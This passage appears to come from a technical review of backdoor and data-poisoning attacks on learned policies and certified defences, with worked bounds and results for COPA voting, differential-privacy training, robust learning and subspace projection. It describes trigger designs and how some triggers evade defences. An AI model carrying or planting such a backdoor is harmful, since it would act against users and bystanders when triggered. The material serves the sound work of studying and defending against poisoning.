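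A third version combined altered joint readings with an instruction tag, and its training data also contained a second tag that meant "behave normally". The trigger tag activated the response on 67 percent of frames. Three tags new to the policy activated it on 48, 32 and 10 percent, while ordinary phrases such as "attack now" never did. The policy seems to have learned partly to respond to words in square brackets, and the training data did little to prevent this.

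When the joint readings were altered but the tag was absent, a combination missing from its training data, the same version never took the target action. But its action was close to the clean one on only 24 percent of frames, so on the other 76 percent it took an action that neither the demonstrator nor the attacker had chosen.

Adding conditions to a trigger can also reduce accidental activation on ordinary inputs. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a one-word trigger was falsely activated by 0.8 to 1.2 percent of ordinary queries, depending on the model. When the trigger required five words, the rate was 0.1 percent for all three models.

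### A mark on only one sensor

An attacker may control the patch that serves as the trigger but not the robot's other sensor readings. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a wheeled robot that steers by a camera and a laser range finder. A printed patch on the floor changes the camera image, while the range readings depend on where the robot is. Each triggered input after deployment therefore combines a marked image with whatever the range finder measures, and some of these combinations may be missing from the training data.

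The effect on attack success depends on how much the distribution of triggered inputs in use differs from the one in training. Let $q_{\text{train}}$ and $q_{\text{use}}$ be the densities of triggered inputs in training and in use. If $q_{\text{use}}\le K\,q_{\text{train}}$ everywhere, the failure rate in use is at most $K$ times the failure rate on the training distribution. For example, a 2 percent failure rate can grow to 20 percent at $K=10$. If some triggered inputs occur only in use, no finite $K$ exists and the bound does not apply.

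Huang and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and tested them on a real robot. They used a generative model to produce many patches instead of one fixed patch, and trained the policy directly towards the target action on the marked inputs. The attack succeeded 83.5 percent of the time, compared with 43.4 percent for the same method with a single fixed patch. At the same poisoning rate of 5 percent, SleeperNets reached 21.3 percent, TrojDRL 34.5 percent and BadRL 57.0 percent. Without the patch, the robot's success rate was 89.1 percent with the poisoned policy and 91.1 percent with an unpoisoned one.

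They attribute the advantage to the varying range readings, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The move from simulation to reality also changed the camera images, and training without random changes in the patch's size, angle and lighting reduced attack success to 56.7 percent. A direct test would vary only the range readings.

The paper supports this with an inequality under which random patches make the attack's loss vary less across range readings. The inequality does not hold in general. If one fixed patch works equally well for every reading, its loss does not vary, and adding a second patch that works only for some readings increases the variation.

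### Smoothness and margins

A theorem could cover faded or slightly altered trigger marks by assuming that the policy's scores change gradually with the input and that the target action's score is clearly the highest. *Lilith* (2026), a paper on triggers that differ between training and use, defines the margin at an input as the target's score minus the highest other score. If moving the input a distance $d$ changes each score by at most $Ld$, it changes the margin by at most $2Ld$. The policy therefore still takes the target action at any input less than $M/(2L)$ from a triggered input with margin $M$. The same argument applies to the correct action around a clean input.

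Suppose the scores are the logarithms of the action probabilities, and the policy gives the correct action probability 0.99 without the sticker and the target action probability 0.99 with it. Both margins are then at least $\ln 99\approx4.6$. If $L=10$ and the sticker's strength runs from 0 to 1, the correct action is guaranteed up to strength 0.23 and the target action from 0.77. Between these strengths, the theorem does not determine the action. Guaranteeing the correct action at half strength would require a margin of 10 without the sticker, and guaranteeing the target action there would require the same margin with the sticker at full strength.

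*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* already assumes smoothness in its theorem on triggering a ReLU network, and the theorem covers even inputs unlike any in the training data if the trigger is strong enough. Most of the other theorems bound error rates, which don't determine margins. A policy can take the target action on every triggered input and still be close to choosing a different action on all of them.

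Smoothness also depends on how one measures distance. Fading a sticker changes the pixel values only slightly, but moving it may change them much more. On a plain background, moving a 3×3 patch by three pixels changes the image as much as moving it to the opposite corner. A useful theorem about displaced marks would need a different assumption, such as that the network responds to a patch the same way wherever it appears, or that the poisoned examples already contain the mark in many positions.

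## Conditions under which poisoned labels cannot change the action

A policy class with a memorization capacity of zero cannot learn a second behaviour for triggered inputs, but even a small neural network usually has ample capacity to do so. To guarantee that poisoned labels do not change such a network's actions, a defender has to change the training procedure, know something about the trigger, or process the inputs before they reach the policy.

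### Letting separately trained policies vote

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a fixed hash function to assign each trajectory, meaning one complete recorded episode, to one of several groups. It trains a separate sub-policy on each group, so a poisoned trajectory can affect only one of them, and the sub-policies vote on the action. The experiments use reinforcement learning from fixed recordings, but the argument applies to any deterministic training algorithm, including behaviour cloning with a fixed random seed.

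Adding or removing a trajectory affects one group, so it can change at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one group and the new version may join another. Altering labels in a drive replaces its trajectory, so it counts as two changes whether the attacker alters one label or all of them.

Let $n_a$ be the number of votes for the winning action $a$ at some input. By Theorem 8 of the paper, the action stays the same as long as the number of changes is at most

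$$\overline K=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-\max_{a'\neq a}\left(n_{a'}+\mathbf 1[a'<a]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The indicator handles ties, which go to the action that comes first in a fixed order. Suppose 50 sub-policies vote 35 to 15 for braking over accelerating at a stickered stop sign. If ten votes switch to accelerating, the two actions tie at 25. If braking comes first in the order, it wins the tie, and the theorem certifies braking against ten changes, which means ten added trajectories or five replaced ones. If accelerating comes first, the formula gives $(35-16)/2=9.5$, which rounds down, so the certificate covers nine changes.

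Wu and colleagues also prove that this bound is tight. With one more change than the bound allows, the action flips for some learning algorithm and some poisoned dataset. Any better certificate must therefore use knowledge of the learning algorithm.

The theorem holds at every input, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. It is stated in terms of the votes of unpoisoned sub-policies, which a victim doesn't have, but the same argument works from the votes of the deployed ones. If the deployed sub-policies vote 35 to 15 for braking and the attacker made at most nine changes, the unpoisoned policy would also brake on that input, and a car could compute this certificate while driving.

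The published certificate sizes were measured in ordinary episodes, so they may not hold at a stickered sign. Unpoisoned sub-policies were trained without stickers, so their votes may be more divided at a stickered sign than at a plain one. If the votes split evenly, there is no certified protection.

Two variants of *COPA* strengthen the guarantee for inputs with close votes by counting votes over several recent inputs. In the paper's example, six sub-policies split three to three on the current input, which certifies the action against zero changes. Over the last seven inputs, the vote is 36 to 6, which certifies it against two. This helped on the Atari game Freeway, where the right action seldom changes from one step to the next, but voting on single inputs was often better on Breakout and a motorway task. A car using this method could ignore a sticker visible for one frame, but it might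 also react late to a pedestrian.

### The data cost of voting

With 50 sub-policies, the certificate can cover at most 25 changes, and each sub-policy learns from about a fiftieth of the data. Using more sub-policies raises this limit but leaves each one with less data.

This trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples for an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of $N/n$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $N$. If a task takes 20 demonstrations to learn, the limit for a dataset of 1,000 is roughly 50 poisoned demonstrations. Voting across 50 groups of 20 demonstrations reaches the same order. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) describes the conjecture as proved in two special cases.

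Voting also seems to protect better than its certificates guarantee, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found for classifiers. The certificate assumes that one poisoned trajectory gives the attacker full control of a sub-policy, but in *SilentCall* the backdoor never formed with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations. If each sub-policy needed that many, controlling 11 of them would take more than 8,000.

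### Adding noise to training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit the influence of each trajectory with noise. Their training procedure caps how much any one trajectory can contribute to an update and then adds random noise to the update. This is differential privacy, a technique that was developed to stop a trained model from revealing whose data it learned from. If $\mathcal M(D)$ is the random policy that results from dataset $D$, and $D'$ differs from $D$ in at most $r$ trajectories, then for every set $\mathcal S$ of policies

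$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in \mathcal S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in \mathcal S]+\zeta .$$

More noise makes $\epsilon$ smaller, and a larger $r$ makes it bigger.

Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of policies that brake at a particular stickered sign. Suppose training on the clean data produces a braking policy with probability 0.8 and an accelerating one with probability 0.2, and take $\zeta=0$. After poisoning, the probability of braking is at least $0.8e^{-\epsilon}$ and the probability of accelerating is at most $0.2e^{\epsilon}$. Braking remains more likely than accelerating if $e^{2\epsilon}<4$, or $\epsilon<0.69$. Theorem 4.4 extends this comparison to any number of actions and any input, including triggered ones.

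The deployed policy is a vote among 50 policies trained with different noise, and the defender has to estimate the probabilities from that vote. *COPA* doesn't require this estimate. At the paper's confidence level of 99.9 percent, a 35 to 15 vote between two actions is too close to certify anything, because chance could produce it even if both actions were equally likely. The winning action needs at least 37 votes.

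The table shows results for policies trained with DQN on 976 recorded trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout. "Changes" is the average number of altered trajectories that the certificate tolerates.

| Training | Freeway, clean return | Freeway, changes | Breakout, clean return | Breakout, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.1 | – | 385.4 | – |
| *COPA*, 50 groups | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |
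| Low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

Medium noise and voting both reduce the return by 15 to 18 percent. For that reduction, noise tolerates almost six times as many changes as voting on Freeway but only 15 percent more on Breakout. The paper's claim of certificates about five times as large refers to the best single state, not the average.

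The figures also depend heavily on the method used to track the noise. The table uses Rényi differential privacy, a version that more precisely measures how privacy loss accumulates over many training steps. With the simpler inequality above, the average for medium noise on Freeway falls from 58.7 to 0.7. A small certificate is therefore weak evidence that an attack of that size would work.

### A guaranteed return does not cover the trigger

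Both papers also certify a minimum return. If returns lie between 0 and $b$ and the policy's average return without poison is $J$, Theorem 4.2 of Liu, Cullen and colleagues guarantees an expected return of at least $e^{-\epsilon}(J-b\zeta)$ after poisoning. This guarantees half the return with 7.17 percent of the trajectories poisoned on Freeway and 2.05 percent on Breakout. They report corresponding shares of 0.008 and 0.0075 percent for *COPA*. (Since 0.008 percent of the 976 Freeway trajectories is less than one trajectory, the *COPA* figures presumably refer to a larger dataset.) *COPA*'s return certificate also requires a deterministic environment and a search through a tree of possible episodes, which limited it to the first 400 of 2,000 steps on Freeway.

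None of these percentages measures behavior on triggered inputs, because the clean task contains none. A policy that accelerates at every stickered sign still satisfies every lower bound of this kind if it drives perfectly otherwise. An action-level certificate at a stickered sign rules that policy out if the unpoisoned policy would have braked there.

The distinction matters even more for continuous actions, because the action-level certificate requires a finite list of actions. On the simulated robot Half-Cheetah, medium noise lowered the return from 96.5 to 87.0, and the certificate guaranteed a return of at least 48.8 with 10 percent of the trajectories poisoned. Reversing the rewards in that share of the data left an actual return of 68.5, but a robot with a backdoor could score as well or better.

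### What the median-based learner can distinguish

The theorems for Robust Behavior Cloning, the median-based learner of Liu, Tang and colleagues, have the same limitation, since they cover only the demonstrator's states and the clean return. A closer look at the training objective shows that this isn't just a gap in the analysis. The learner solves

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi'}\;\operatorname{median}_{j}\bigl(\ell_j(\pi)-\ell_j(\pi')\bigr),$$

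where $\ell_j$ is the average loss on batch $j$, and most batches contain no poison.

Let $\pi$ be the demonstrator's policy and $\pi'$ a copy that accelerates at stickered signs. The two have the same loss on every batch without poison, so the median difference is zero, whichever policy's loss is subtracted from the other's. The objective therefore ranks the clean and backdoored policies equally in a direct comparison. Using the median removes most of the incentive to learn the backdoor but does not penalize learning it.

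The policy the learner returns therefore depends on the optimisation. The practical algorithm reshuffles the data at each step and follows the gradient of the median batch, which may contain poison. The published experiments used no trigger, so they don't show which policy the learner would return when there is one. The method runs about as fast as ordinary cloning, but it needs an upper limit on the share of corrupted data to set the batch size.

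*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses a small set of vetted demonstrations as additional information. A classifier learns to tell these from the rest of the data, and its output sets each trajectory's weight in training. If the vetted data never contain the mark, an ideal classifier would give poisoned trajectories a weight of zero, because the separation between marked and unmarked inputs that helps the attacker would also make the poison detectable. But a classifier trained on a few vetted drives could easily overlook a small sticker.

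### When the learner knows the possible triggers

Manoj and Blum prove results that do cover triggered inputs, under a strong assumption. The learner knows a set $\mathcal F$ of possible triggers that includes the attacker's, and none of them changes the correct label. It can then minimise the robust loss

$$\frac1{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal F}\mathbf 1\left[h(\delta(x))\neq y\right],$$

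which counts a training example as a mistake if any allowed trigger would make the classifier $h$ get it wrong. Minimising this loss is a form of adversarial training.

In ordinary training, fitting the poisoned examples costs nothing, because no clean example shows a stickered sign. The robust loss also checks every clean stop sign with the sticker on it. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the data is poisoned, a share $c$ of the clean examples have "brake" as the correct label, and the classifier accelerates at a share $q$ of stickered signs. With plenty of data, its robust loss is at least

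$$\rho(1-q)+(1-\rho)\,c\,q .$$

At $\rho=5\%$ and $c=1/2$, the training error is 5 percent for a classifier that always brakes at stickered signs and 47.5 percent for one that always accelerates. The majority threshold from behaviour cloning applies here too, but now the clean stickered signs outnumber the poisoned ones.

Theorem 14 turns this into a test in which the learner rejects the data as poisoned if the lowest achievable robust loss is well above zero. If that loss is close to zero, the resulting classifier resists every trigger in the set. When Manoj and Blum added poison to handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned data, as expected, and classifiers with low robust loss in training also had low robust loss on new images.

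Rejecting a whole dataset is drastic, so Manoj and Blum also study how to remove the poison. Theorem 17 covers datasets in which up to a third of the examples are poisoned. If a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set on which some classifier has low robust loss, then minimising the robust loss on that set gives a robust classifier. Conversely, Theorem 18 shows that for a poisoned share $\alpha$ of up to one sixth, a learner that withstands a share of $2\alpha$ can be turned into a filter. This is plausible because a robust classifier disagrees with the poisoned labels, so its mistakes help identify the examples to discard. Manoj and Blum attribute the factor of two to their proof technique.

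Filtering and robust learning are therefore nearly equivalent in how much data they need, so a defence that never filters explicitly still solves a problem about as hard as filtering. They are equivalent in computing time only when the robust loss can be minimised efficiently. This holds for linear classifiers with suitable sets of added marks, such as all vectors up to a given length, but it can fail in other cases.

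The method also needs more data, because the number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions and an error of 5 percent, this raises the requirement from about 2,100 examples to about 42,000, again ignoring constants.

Knowing the possible triggers is the most demanding requirement. If the real trigger lies outside the defender's set, the theorems don't apply. If the defender includes patches large enough to hide the sign, to be safe, no classifier can have a low robust loss even on clean data, and the test rejects everything.

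### Removing directions that clean inputs never use

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence for a user who has downloaded a finished policy and can't retrain it. The user runs the policy in a trigger-free environment, such as a closed test track, and records the states it visits. The $d$ directions in which these states vary most span a "safe subspace". From then on, the user projects each input onto this subspace before passing it to the policy.

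The assumption is that the trigger adds a vector $f$ at right angles to the safe subspace. If $P$ is the projection, then

$$P(s+f)=Ps+Pf=Ps,$$

so the policy receives the same input with and without the mark. These are the unused directions that make attacks easiest. In the linear models that a single example can poison, the backdoor consists entirely of a weight along such a direction. Projection makes that weight irrelevant and restores the unpoisoned output exactly, on triggered inputs too.

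For other policies, Theorem 4 bounds the loss in value when triggers are present. With rewards between 0 and 1, and with enough clean samples, it is at most

$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i}+\epsilon .$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the action probabilities change with the input, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean states in the $i$-th direction, and $\epsilon$ is the error from estimating the subspace. This guarantee concerns return in episodes where the attacker is free to use the trigger, so a policy that crashes at signs with stickers can't satisfy it by driving well elsewhere.

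The first term accounts for the loss from discarding directions that clean inputs use slightly. At $L=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a discarded variance of one millionth, it is 1 out of a possible 10. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100 out of a possible 100, so the bound is vacuous. The required number of clean samples grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000. More clean samples are also needed as the gap in variance between used and unused directions narrows.

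Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games. In Boxing, the state was 32 bytes of game memory and the trigger was a byte that is otherwise always zero. Two dozen clean samples were enough to restore normal play. In Breakout, the input had 28,224 pixel values and the best safe subspace had about 20,000 dimensions. An estimate from $n$ samples can have at most $n$ dimensions, so the defence needed tens of thousands of clean samples. It also had to keep enough directions to preserve the information the policy needed, but not so many that the trigger remained. *ORAN-DEFEND* applies the same projection to controllers for mobile networks and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean states.

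An attacker can choose a trigger that survives the projection and is still separate from the clean inputs. Suppose two dashboard warning lights are never on together in normal operation. The clean inputs are then $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the trigger is $(1,1)$. No clean input matches the trigger, so an unrestricted learner can learn the backdoor perfectly. But the clean inputs vary in both directions, so the safe subspace is the whole plane and the projection changes nothing. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, found the same weakness in Breakout, where a trigger made of a missing tile survived the projection.
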